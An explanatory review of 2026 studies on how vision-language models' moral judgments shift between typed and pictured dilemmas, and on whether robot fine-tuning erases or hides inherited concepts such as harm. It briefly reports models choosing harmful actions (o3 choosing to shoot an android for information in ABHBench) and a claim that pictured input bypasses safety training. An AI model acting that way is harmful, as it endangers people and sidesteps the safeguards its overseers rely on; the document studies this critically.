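To refuse a request for a poison recipe, a model only has to recognise and respond to one harm, but many moral decisions involve conflicting considerations. Suppose a car with faulty brakes is heading for six people, and the driver could turn it and kill three others instead. A model deciding what the driver should do has to weigh the lives saved against the harm of acting. It could refuse every harmful request, typed or pictured, and still weigh these considerations differently when it sees the scene than when it reads a description.

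### One dilemma in three forms

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates variations on 23 dilemmas. It can change how many people are on each side, who they are, whether the person deciding gains from acting, and whether the harm is a means of saving others or a side effect. The dataset has about 84,000 cases. Six models had to answer "yes" or "no", without explanation, to each dilemma in three forms:

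- *Text*: the model receives a short typed description.
- *Caption*: the model first describes a picture of the dilemma and copies out the words printed in it. It then answers from what it wrote.
- *Picture*: the model receives the picture itself, a scene in the style of a simple computer game with the description printed in it.

A picture contains details that the short description leaves out, such as the setting, and these could change a model's answer. The caption puts those details into words. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute any difference between answers to the short description and the caption to the added detail, and any difference between answers to the caption and the picture to the visual input.

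### Lives, self-interest and social groups

One experiment varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, the probability that Llama-3.2-90B chose to act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio increased, but with pictures it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The model was therefore more willing to act with pictures than with text when many lives would be lost, and less willing when many would be saved. Most models' answers to captions were close to their answers to text, so the added detail does not explain the change.

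LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed in a different way. It chose to act about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the picture bypassed its safety training. But the model was insensitive to the number of lives at stake in all three forms, so the picture changed its usual answer rather than how it weighed lives. A tendency to say "yes" to questions about pictures would produce the same result. Rewording the questions so that "yes" meant not acting would test this.

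Yang and colleagues also estimated how two other considerations affected the decision to act. The table gives these effects in log odds, so +0.46 would raise a 50% chance of acting to about 61%. A negative number means the consideration made a model less likely to act.

| Model and consideration | Text | Caption | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, personal gain | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |
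| Llama-3.2-90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |

A gain for the decision-maker made LLaVA less likely to act when it was given text but more likely when it was given pictures. The Qwen3-VL models shifted in the same direction. Llama's tendency to avoid harming one person as a means of saving others disappeared with pictures, but 0.18 of the total change of 0.48 had already appeared with the caption, so more than a third of the shift came from the added detail.

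The models also became less sensitive to who was at risk. With text, they strongly preferred saving humans over animals, and favoured the young over the old and civilians over criminals. With pictures, nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues interpret a separate experiment with trolley problems as showing stronger demographic bias with pictures, because people's characteristics accounted for 95% of what drove Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions, compared with 58% with captions. But these are shares of a total, so the fall in the influence of numbers, from about 22% to under 5%, would raise the other shares even if those influences had not become stronger.

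Two models were less affected by the change of form. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across the three forms than the eight-billion-parameter version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed numbers about as well with pictures as with text. Larger models may be more consistent in general, but one pair of Qwen models is little evidence for this.

### Seeing the scene or reading the words

Because the description is printed in the image, it is hard to tell what the pictures changed. To use the number of lives at stake, a model has to read it from the image, whereas the other two forms give it as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues checked whether the models could read the pictures. In the experiment on numbers, every model's transcript matched the printed words by at least 95%. In the trolley experiment, the match was only 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because refusals to transcribe counted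 as failures.

But a model that can copy out a number when asked may still make little use of it when answering a different question. The results on social groups hint at this. Wealth, health and education aren't visible in the game's characters and appear only in the printed words. If preferences based on them also faded, seeing the characters can't be the reason. How printed words look can also matter. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models written evidence as an image, and highlighting the words that contained the answer affected which source they followed much more than recolouring the whole passage did.

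Showing the models an image of only the printed description would separate the two explanations. If their answers were just as insensitive to the numbers, the problem would be reading text in an image. Without this control, the experiment shows that the models' moral judgments depended on the form of the input, but not that seeing people in danger distorted them.

The claim that pictures bypass safety training also has weak support. Part of the evidence is that Gemini's refusal rate fell by about half a percentage point with pictures, but the rate was already about 1% or lower with text.

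### Ranking actions in the same picture

Moral judgments about real scenes usually depend on details that nobody has written down. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such details. They paired 8,444 generated images with 21,977 typed descriptions of actions. About three people rated each action from 1 to 5 for moral acceptability and said whether they had relied on the text, the image or both.

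In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from a stranger. This sounds risky, but the image shows a person suffering from the heat and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. People rated the action as neutral and said they had used both the image and the text. They relied on the text alone to judge that pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle was wrong.

Park and colleagues then took pairs of actions that shared an image and whose average ratings differed by at least one point. They checked whether a model gave the higher rating to the action that people found more acceptable, counting a tie as half right. Guessing would score 50%. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 53% and 62%. Predicting each person's ordering from the other two people's ratings was right 71.8% of the time. When Park and colleagues left out the actions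 that people disagreed about most, this rose to 79.9%, and the best model scored 66.4%.

The scores depended on what people had based their ratings on. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly.

| Model | Both actions: image | Text vs image | Text vs image and text | Image vs image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.6 | 47.8 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
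| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 51.6 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.7 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 43.6 |

Models did worst on pairs in which one rating was based on the image alone and the other on image and text together. They seem unable to distinguish an image that determines a judgment from one that only modifies it. The commercial models' scores below 50% are too uncertain to show that they do worse than guessing. Pairs that compared a rating based on text alone with one based on image and text were easier, probably because the text-based ratings tended to be extreme.

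Even when both ratings were based on the text alone, the models ordered only 56% to 69% of pairs correctly, so these results don't show that the models would have judged correctly from words. Part of the difficulty must lie in the moral comparison itself, or in how precisely people's ratings can be predicted.

Other results suggest more directly that the models make too little use of the image. In cases where people had relied on the image, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations based the verdict on the text alone or on no specific evidence. Another language model classified the explanations and agreed with people only 71.5% of the time, so Park and colleagues also tried removing the evidence. When an explanation relied on the image, replacing the image with a grey patch changed the rating by a point or more in 31% to 44% of cases. When an explanation relied on the text, removing the text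 changed the rating by that much in 49% to 66% of cases.

Pictures changed the models' judgments too much in the Moral Dilemma Simulation and too little in MM-SCALE. Both could happen if models use typed words more effectively than information they have to extract from an image. In the simulation, the relevant facts were all in the image, so the models failed to use them all. In MM-SCALE, the action was typed, so the models could judge it from the words and neglect the image.

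### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

Yang and colleagues explain their results with the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. They suggest that pictures trigger something like intuition in models, while text allows deliberation.

The theory fits only half of their findings. According to the research on moral judgment that they cite, intuition makes people quickly averse to harming someone, while deliberation leads them to calculate that harming one person could save five. If pictures made models more intuitive, the number of people saved should affect their judgments less, which was true of most models. They should also judge using a person as a means more harshly, but Llama and GPT-4o-mini judged it less harshly.

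The models had no chance to deliberate over the text either, because they had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. In the caption condition they wrote a description first, and their instructions asked them to include the consequences and the moral conflict. But most models also weighed the numbers sensibly with plain text, so writing an analysis can't explain the difference.

Letting models reason has had little consistent effect on their moral judgments, which is evidence against a lack of slow thinking as the explanation for why judgments differ between text and images. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched reasoning on and off in five models judging 100 written moral scenarios. The verdict changed in only 1% to 9% of scenarios, although some models reasoned very briefly. Park and colleagues tested reasoning with images and found no reliable benefit.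 It raised Qwen3-VL's score for ordering actions from 57.7% to 61.5% but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.3% to 53.1%, in part because reasoning led models to give more actions the same rating. The comparison with human thinking is best treated as an analogy. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a second way of thinking, is that models extract and use information less reliably from images than from text.

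### Newer models and pictures without words

The six models in Yang and colleagues' study are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so newer tests matter. In *ValueGround*, Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026) also removed the problem of printed text. They took 224 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes, and had six models predict which of two opposing answers was closer to a country's average. The models received the answers either as words or as two pictures of the same scene that differed only in the relevant detail.

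Accuracy averaged 72.8% with words and 62.6% with pictures, where guessing would score 50%. Some attitudes are hard to draw, such as the view that having children is a duty to society, so Wang and colleagues also asked the models to match the pictures to the written answers. On the questions where a model did this correctly, accuracy still averaged 72.6% with words and 64.9% with pictures. The models may still have misunderstood some of these pictures, since matching a picture to a given sentence is easier than interpreting it unaided.

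On those same questions, the gap was 11.1 points for Mistral Small 3.2, 5.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.9 for GPT-5.4 mini, so some newer models may have nearly closed it. But the test measures how well a model predicts a country's values, and a model could do that perfectly even if its own judgments changed when a scene was shown instead of described.

The gap may not be specific to morality. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models' preferences among products mostly stayed the same when the scene around them changed, with correlations above 0.9 in most cases. These preferences correlated less with those from a typed list, at 0.56 to 0.60, though the list gave only the products' names.

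Pictures can also make models less likely to choose harmful actions. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* in which an android can obtain useful information by shooting another android. Given only a typed description, OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot 87.3% of the time and GPT-4o 22.9%. When the researchers added screenshots, these rates fell to 40.2% and 0.2%. The rate fell in all seven models they tested this way, though by little more than one percentage point in Mistral Small 3.1.

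This contradicts any general claim that pictures make models more permissive, but it isn't clear that seeing the scene caused the change. Adding dialogue from the game instead of screenshots also lowered the rate in all seven models, and it had a larger effect than the screenshots in Gemma 3 and two Mistral models. More context in either form apparently made the models less likely to choose to shoot. The result also comes from a single dilemma in a well-known game, although replacing the characters' names did not shift the answers in any consistent direction.

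### When a judgment should change

A model can be consistent and still judge badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent model in Yang and colleagues' study, but in all three forms it was more willing than the others to act for personal gain. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models' moral reasoning varied far less from one typed dilemma to another than people's does, and interpreted this as a lack of sensitivity to context.

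A change in judgment between text and pictures is not always a loss. With text, the models in Yang and colleagues' study preferred saving women over men and the poor over the rich. Many people would not mind if a model lost those preferences when shown pictures, though indifference between a person and a chicken would be alarming. *ABHBench* counts refusing to shoot as a failure to protect humans, but a reader could equally see it as decency.

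People also respond differently to what they see and hear than to what they read. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, cite research in which images provoke moral reactions almost instantly, while text takes more effort to interpret. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group read pairs of replies and another heard them. The groups preferred the same reply for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. The prompts were not moral dilemmas, however.

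There is little direct evidence on people's moral judgments. Park and colleagues compared their ratings with earlier labels that other people had given to text alone. The two often differed, but about as often when raters said that only the text had mattered, so different raters and rating scales could explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues did not test people on their dilemmas, so we don't know whether pictures would make people's answers less sensitive to numbers too.

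A reasonable standard is that a judgment should change when the picture adds something morally relevant, as with the bottle of water, and otherwise stay the same. Llama's flat response to the number of lives fails that standard because the picture and the text presented the same trade-off.

Stating in words which value should come first may not correct such failures. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested this with ten models that robotics researchers use, none larger than about eight billion parameters. The models chose what a household robot should do in pictured scenes, such as one with a spill in the hallway and a woman crying beside it. When the instruction named a value that conflicted with a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action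 served, it followed such instructions less than 30% of the time.

Training worked much better. After Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on these scenes, its compliance in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Its accuracy at following instructions about values also rose from 48.0% to 53.5% in a separate test with written questions and replies. So what a model learns about weighing values in pictures can carry over to text, at least a little.

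## What robot training does to inherited concepts

The models in *RobotValues* only had to choose what a robot should do. To move an arm, a vision-language model needs further training on recorded demonstrations, which changes the weights its concepts depend on. The argument that learned values survive assumes that the concept of harm is still usable after this training. Robot training is a harder test of that assumption than adding pictures or speech, because a robot model no longer has to produce language.

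### Why robot training can damage earlier abilities

Training adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the error on the current examples. For weights θ, one step of robot training is

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step and L measures how far the predicted movements are from the demonstrated ones. Researchers call the derivative ∂L/∂θ the gradient. If a step happens to weaken the model's ability to recognise a stop sign, L doesn't rise, so later steps have no reason to repair the damage. Training runs often last tens of thousands of steps, and small losses can add up.

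Narrow data makes this worse. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration contains many camera frames and movements but only one instruction. If a picture of an open drawer nearly always comes with the instruction to close it, the model can predict the movement from the picture alone. They argue that this imbalance tends to make models rely on visual shortcuts and lose their understanding of language.

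The new kind of output is another cause. Models such as OpenVLA output movements as tokens, and developers often reuse the tokens that the language model was least likely to produce. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, before any robot training, Gemma 3 gave movements encoded this way a far lower probability than movements written out in words. The error therefore starts high, and the weights may have to change a lot to reduce it. The demonstrations also never require an answer in words, so training does nothing to preserve the ability to give one.

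A separate action network adds a further problem, because it starts with random weights. Let h be the backbone activations that the network takes as input. The gradient for the backbone's weights is then

∂L/∂θ = (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂h

The last factor is how much training the action network has had. While its weights are still close to random, the gradient contains little information about which activations would be useful, but it changes the backbone anyway. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, learned more slowly and followed instructions less well for this reason. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also lists untrained action networks as a source of damage. They can't be the only source,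 since OpenVLA has no such network and still lost abilities.

Adding vision to a text model is usually less risky than training it to control a robot, because the model still answers in words and developers can include plain text in its training, as they did for Qwen3-VL. But full fine-tuning on narrow data can also cause losses in models that don't control robots, as it did in the audio model Mellow.

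### Signs, symbols and colours

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. They gave both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, each with a question such as "Do you see a cup?", and plotted the middle-layer vectors for the object's name. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each kind of object in Prismatic, but the clusters overlapped in OpenVLA.

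This is weak evidence on its own. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and Kachaev and colleagues call the plots illustrative only. The vectors also came from a word in the question, so the clusters may partly reflect the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" rather than what the model recognised in the photographs.

Their main evidence comes from VL-Think, a set of simulated scenes in which several boards show different signs or symbols. OpenVLA was told, for example, to put a carrot on the yield sign, and succeeded if the carrot ended up on the correct board. Prismatic can't move a robot, so it was given a still image and asked whether the board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table gives the percentage of successes.

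| Knowledge tested | Prismatic (answering in words) | OpenVLA (placing the carrot) |
|---|---|---|
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 |
| Arrows | 47 | 26 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 |
| Odd and even numbers | 45 | 43 |
| Colours | 69 | 69 |

Kachaev and colleagues suspect that robot models lose knowledge about things missing from the robot training data. If so, knowledge of colour would survive because it helps a robot pick out the right object.

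However, the two columns come from different tests. OpenVLA could fail because it doesn't recognise the sign, recognises it but doesn't act on it, or drops the carrot. Dropping the carrot can't explain much, because the researchers placed it where the robot could reliably grasp it, and the robot put it on the right colour 69% of the time. But the test can't separate the other two explanations.

The equal scores for colour are also hard to compare, because Prismatic's is the share of correct answers and OpenVLA's is the share of successful placements. OpenVLA's knowledge of colour may therefore have improved or worsened. A version of OpenVLA with extra training reached 82% on colour, which is above the Prismatic score that Kachaev and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit.

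If there are three boards, as the possible answers suggest, placing the carrot at random would succeed about a third of the time. OpenVLA did no better than that on public information signs, weather icons, arrows, traffic signs and laundry symbols. Its parent model, Prismatic, was also hardly better than guessing on laundry symbols, so OpenVLA had little to lose there. On the other four, Prismatic's answers clearly reflected knowledge that OpenVLA did not use when it moved the carrot.

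Some of these signs express rules, such as "no dogs allowed". If Kachaev and colleagues are right about the cause, the concept of harm is probably more at risk than colour, because a robot rarely needs the concept of harm to imitate someone moving a carrot. They did not test this.

To test whether categories of ordinary objects remained readable, the researchers trained a probe to sort photographs into 100 classes using OpenVLA's activations. The probe was right 79.9% of the time before OpenVLA was tuned on a new robot task and 77.5% afterwards. Guessing would score 1%, so a robot model's activations can still contain a great deal about what a photograph shows. The researchers did not probe Prismatic, so these figures don't show how much the original robot training had changed.

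### Scores below guessing

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much more severe loss. When they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on robot demonstrations, its score on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87 to 0.04. They conclude that robot training overwrites the features the model needs to answer questions about pictures.

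The score is too low to support that conclusion. Guessing would have done far better, as with the zeros on the same test after Cui and colleagues' ablation, so the model had probably stopped producing answers the scoring could count. The score could also be an F1 score for "yes" answers, which researchers sometimes report for POPE. A model that always answered "no" would score zero on that measure.

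Under either explanation, the model could have kept all its concepts of objects, though it may also have lost some. Yu and colleagues don't show the model's raw answers or compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which would help settle this.

Hancock and colleagues' results for OpenVLA show a similar pattern. The model scored zero on ten of 12 benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn some points. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, Prismatic scored 66.2 on the English version and 55.7 on the Chinese one, while OpenVLA scored 0 and 43.0. The two versions contain largely the same questions, so a model that had lost the relevant visual concepts should have failed both. OpenVLA's zero on the English version could instead come from how the scoring handled unusable answers.

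In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked robot models trained from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model from Google, to describe pictures. The replies from π0.5 included "Wood Wood Wood", "Robot Bot Bot" and strings of garbled characters. On a standard set of captioned photographs, π0.5 scored 9.4 for overlap with human captions, compared with 33.6 for PaliGemma. But some replies named things in the scene, such as "Kitchen pan". Some of the model's concepts of objects evidently still influenced its output, even though it could no longer form a sentence.

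### Erased, hidden and unexpressed concepts

When a robot model fails a question about a concept, the concept may be in one of three conditions.

- It is *erased* if the model's activations no longer distinguish cases of the concept from other things.
- It is *hidden* if the activations still make the distinction but the model doesn't use it to choose its output.
- It is *unexpressed* if it still influences the output, but the model doesn't give an answer in the form the test requires.

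Research on text models gives reason to take the milder conditions seriously. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes performance as knowledge plus the ability to apply it to a task, and argues that later training can damage that ability while leaving the knowledge in place. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites studies in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that seemed lost. It concludes that accuracy measured at a single point can't show whether knowledge was erased or only hidden.

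For Yu and colleagues' model, the first step would be to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", ignoring all other tokens. If "yes" is usually more probable when the picture contains a fork, the model still has the concept but does not express it. If the choice is no better than guessing, researchers could train a probe to detect forks from the activations. They could also retrain the model briefly on questions about cups and knives, leaving out forks so that the retraining does not teach the concept again, and then ask about forks. As a control, they should give the same retraining to a model that never had the concept.

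| Condition of the concept | Choosing only between "yes" and "no" | Probe, or brief retraining on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpressed | better than guessing | better than guessing |
| Hidden | no better than guessing | better than guessing |
| Erased | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish, because a better probe might still find the concept. A concept may also be partly erased and partly hidden.

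One result does point to a loss inside the model. *VLA-GSE* (2026) describes an experiment on the DINOv2 encoder in OpenVLA. Researchers could use the original encoder's output to estimate well how far away things were, but they could no longer do this after robot training had changed the encoder. The test used the encoder's output directly, so an inability to answer in words can't explain the failure. The loss is surprising because a robot arm constantly has to deal with distances.

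These distinctions also matter for refusals. A robot model that replies "Wood Wood Wood" to harmful requests will refuse none of them, whether its concept of harm is erased, hidden or unexpressed. Comparing its responses with the original model's therefore can't show whether robot training has damaged its values. Researchers would need to probe the model for the concept of harm, or compare the probabilities it gives to a refusal and to a helpful answer. None of the studies described here tried either test on a robot model, so they don't show whether the concepts behind refusals survive. Even if they do, a robot model might represent an instruction or a hazard without acting on it.

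### Resistance to forgetting robot tasks

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) may seem to contradict all this. The study trained π0 and Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.5 on ten simulated tasks, one after another, then measured how far success on earlier tasks had fallen.

During each new task, the researchers mixed in stored examples from the earlier ones, amounting to 20% of each task's data. Success on earlier tasks then fell by about three percentage points on average for GR00T and not at all for π0. For small models trained from scratch, it fell by 13 to 25 points. Without the stored examples, success on earlier tasks in one group fell by 70 points for π0 and 75 for GR00T.

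This finding concerns skills learned during robot training. The old and new tasks all required the model to output movements, and the researchers measured success by whether the robot completed the task. A model could still complete all ten tasks after losing the meaning of every traffic sign, because no task depended on those meanings. The stored examples also gave the model more practice in exactly the skills that the researchers tested. To protect inherited concepts in the same way, developers would have to keep training the model on images and text that involve those concepts.

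The study does offer some support for the idea that a model can retain knowledge it appears to have lost. When a model seemed to have forgotten a robot task, a few steps of further training restored its performance. Finding out whether inherited concepts would return as easily would require the tests described above.

### Ways to protect the backbone

The most direct way to protect inherited concepts is to freeze the backbone and train only the new parts. This leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, but the robot may not work. Driess and colleagues report a 0% success rate with a frozen backbone, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in its earlier training. Kachaev and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's vision encoder while tuning the model on new tasks, and it succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 23% to 81% when they trained the encoder too. SmolVLA does work with a frozen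 backbone, but Aissi and colleagues argue that freezing limits how well a model can adapt to controlling a robot.

Yu and colleagues avoid this limit by using two copies of the vision-language model. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot using the frozen copy's activations at every layer. In simulation, the success rate was 64.5%, compared with 55.2% for a single trained copy and 58.8% when both copies were trained, so more than half of the gain over the single copy came from keeping one frozen. After training to pick up red, green and blue blocks with a real robot arm, the two-copy model picked up a yellow one in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for the single copy.

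The frozen copy keeps every concept it had, but using it requires running a second model. The robot may still not use those concepts, because the action network that produces its movements receives input only from the trained copy. The trained copy may take little from the frozen one beyond what helps it imitate demonstrations.

#### Mixing in images and text

Developers can also mix ordinary questions about pictures into the robot training, so that the training error rises if the model loses the ability to answer them. Results vary widely. When Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of robot data and ordinary data, scores on general visual tests still fell steeply. Hancock and colleagues tested two finished models whose training had also included ordinary data, MolmoAct and π0.5. On questions about text in photographs, MolmoAct scored 57.5 and π0.5 scored 10.0.

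MolmoAct also scored 1.2 and 2.0 on two multiple-choice tests, far below chance, so part of its apparent loss may again come from the form of its answers. The models differ in size and design, so it is hard to say how much the mixture itself contributed. Xu, Zhu and their colleagues also object that anyone who later adapts such a robot to a new task has to collect, store and train on the extra data as well.

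#### Blocking the action network's gradients

Driess and colleagues' method, knowledge insulation, prevents the untrained action network from changing the backbone. The network still receives the backbone's activations, but training treats them as constants when calculating gradients. As *FineART* (2026) explains, this makes the gradient of the action network's error zero for all the backbone's weights. The method changes which weights the error can update, but not what the model computes for a given input.

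The backbone still has to learn about robots, so it trains on movement tokens alongside ordinary images and text. Driess and colleagues report that this model learned quickly, followed instructions better and put the spoon in the bin. Their method prevents the damage caused by the untrained network, but the backbone still learns from narrow demonstrations and has to produce a new kind of token. Insulation therefore does not guarantee that a rarely used concept survives.

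#### Writing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues instead made the robot data resemble the data the model was originally trained on. They used Google's Gemini to rewrite demonstrations as text containing a subtask, a rough plan such as "move left", and the exact movements written as numbers. They trained Gemma 3 on this text using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The resulting model kept more than 85% of the original model's performance on questions about pictures.

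To test whether the wording was responsible, they trained a second version that replaced the digits in the movements with rarely used tokens. It kept about as much of its visual knowledge as the first, and they conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preserving it. But the second version also learned to write its subtasks and plans in ordinary words, which may have helped to preserve its language ability.

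The two versions of the model scored similarly on questions about pictures, but the way they wrote movements affected the robot's success more. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon*, the version that wrote movements as ordinary numbers succeeded in 60% of attempts, while the version that used special tokens succeeded in 30%. Preserving knowledge is therefore not enough to make a robot apply it. The method is also slow, typically taking about six seconds to generate each set of movements. The robot could move its gripper from place to place but not rotate it.

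#### Anchoring to a vision model

Kachaev and colleagues kept OpenVLA's activations close to those of C-RADIOv3, a separate vision model whose weights they froze. While tuning OpenVLA on robot tasks, they rewarded similarity between the two models' vectors for the same image patches:

loss = movement error − 0.2 · average similarity

This worked best in the middle layers. Average success rose from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and from 66% to 72% with unfamiliar textures and backgrounds. On VL-Think, scores rose from 69% to 82% for colours and from 40% to 48% for shapes. Scores for traffic signs stayed at about 28%, and those for weather icons fell from 32% to 27%.

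After this training, the probe for 100 kinds of object reached 82.1%, above the 79.9% measured before any tuning of OpenVLA. Anchoring must therefore have added visual information from C-RADIOv3 as well as preventing some loss. The added information is useful for a robot, but it makes the improved scores poor evidence that OpenVLA's inherited concepts survived. A vision model is also unlikely to supply what the original model learned about harm from text.

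#### Merging weights

Aissi and colleagues repair a robot model after its training. For each layer, they subtract the parent's weights from the robot model's weights, which gives the change that robot training made. They split this change into components C₁, C₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest, and choose how much of each to keep:

W_merged = W_parent + α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + …

Setting every α to 1 gives the robot model, and setting every α to 0 gives the parent. Aissi and colleagues trained the α values on captions from the parent and movements from the robot model, leaving both models' weights unchanged.

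Merging raised π0.5's accuracy on questions about photographs from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. Its average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks hardly changed, falling from 91% to 90%. Simpler mixtures did much worse. A plain average of the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST, a related robot model, answered 21.7% of the questions correctly and completed none of the robot tasks.

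This recovery doesn't show that the concepts had survived in π0.5, because merging puts the parent's weights back. Even if robot training had erased every concept, setting every α to 0 would restore them all, since the result would be the parent. Aissi and colleagues' solution partly does this. On average across layers, it gave no weight to the 200 largest components, so it undid the biggest changes that robot training had made.

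The result shows that a model can control a simulated arm without most of the damage to its language. The changes that harmed its answers were largely separable from those it needed for movement. A developer could try the same method to restore a parent model's refusals, but would have to test those refusals directly, because Aissi and colleagues measured only captions, answers to questions and success on robot tasks.

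## Whether what a robot model represents governs what it does

A robot model could keep all the concepts it inherited but not use them when it moves. The last premise of the argument that learned values survive is that responses learned from text also govern new outputs, including a robot's movements. Ordinary instructions test the link between concepts and movement more cleanly than harmful ones, because the right movement is clear and the model has practised it.

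### When the instruction names a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed only the object the instruction named. They used ten simulated scenes from LIBERO, a standard collection of tabletop robot tasks, with six objects in each. The usual instruction for each scene names one object. They instead named one of the other five, all of which the robot could see and reach.

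Two of their four models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn from video how a scene changes as well as how to move. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot clearly went for each object and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

| Model and setting | Went for named object | Completed task with it | Went for original object | Completed task with it |
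|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

All four models succeed at least 98% of the time in these simulated scenes when given the usual instructions, so those scores don't reveal the problem.

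The likely explanation is the visual shortcut that Xu, Zhu and colleagues warned about. In these scenes, the layout alone identifies the usual task, so a model can learn the right movement without using the instruction.

Models do follow instructions when the training data don't allow this shortcut. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used another part of LIBERO, in which all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen with the same objects. Only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, so a model has to learn to use it. When Jang and colleagues replaced the usual instruction with one for a different task, two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials, about as often as they completed the usual one. Models of the same design can therefore follow or disregard an instruction, depending on whether they needed it to tell tasks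 apart during training.

### What the new name changes inside the model

The models that went for the wrong object still responded to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the scenes with one usual object, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the shared kitchen. When they replaced only the names of objects with random nouns, success fell only to 96.6% and 81.5%.

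Probes could identify the object named in the new instruction almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent the new target but don't use it to choose a movement. This is weak evidence because the probes read activations at the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. Recovering "BBQ sauce" from its own tokens shows little more than that the word is still there. Probing the image positions, or the action network that produces the movements, would better show which other parts of the model the information reached.

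The researchers also converted activations from the middle of each model into movements, as if those layers were the last. Changing the named object changed these intermediate movements, and an unrelated sentence changed them more. But the researchers measured only the size of the change, so the movements may not have shifted towards the newly named object.

Jiang and colleagues used attention to estimate how much of the action network's input comes from the instruction rather than from the images or the robot's joints. For π0.5, the share was 26–28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks. They conclude that instructions contribute weakly, but the share is a poor guide to influence. On RoboTwin, an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success by about a third, from 72.8% to 48.9%. Success fell by the same proportion in LIBERO's one-object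 scenes, where the instruction's share was about fifteen times larger.

In one example, the researchers changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up.

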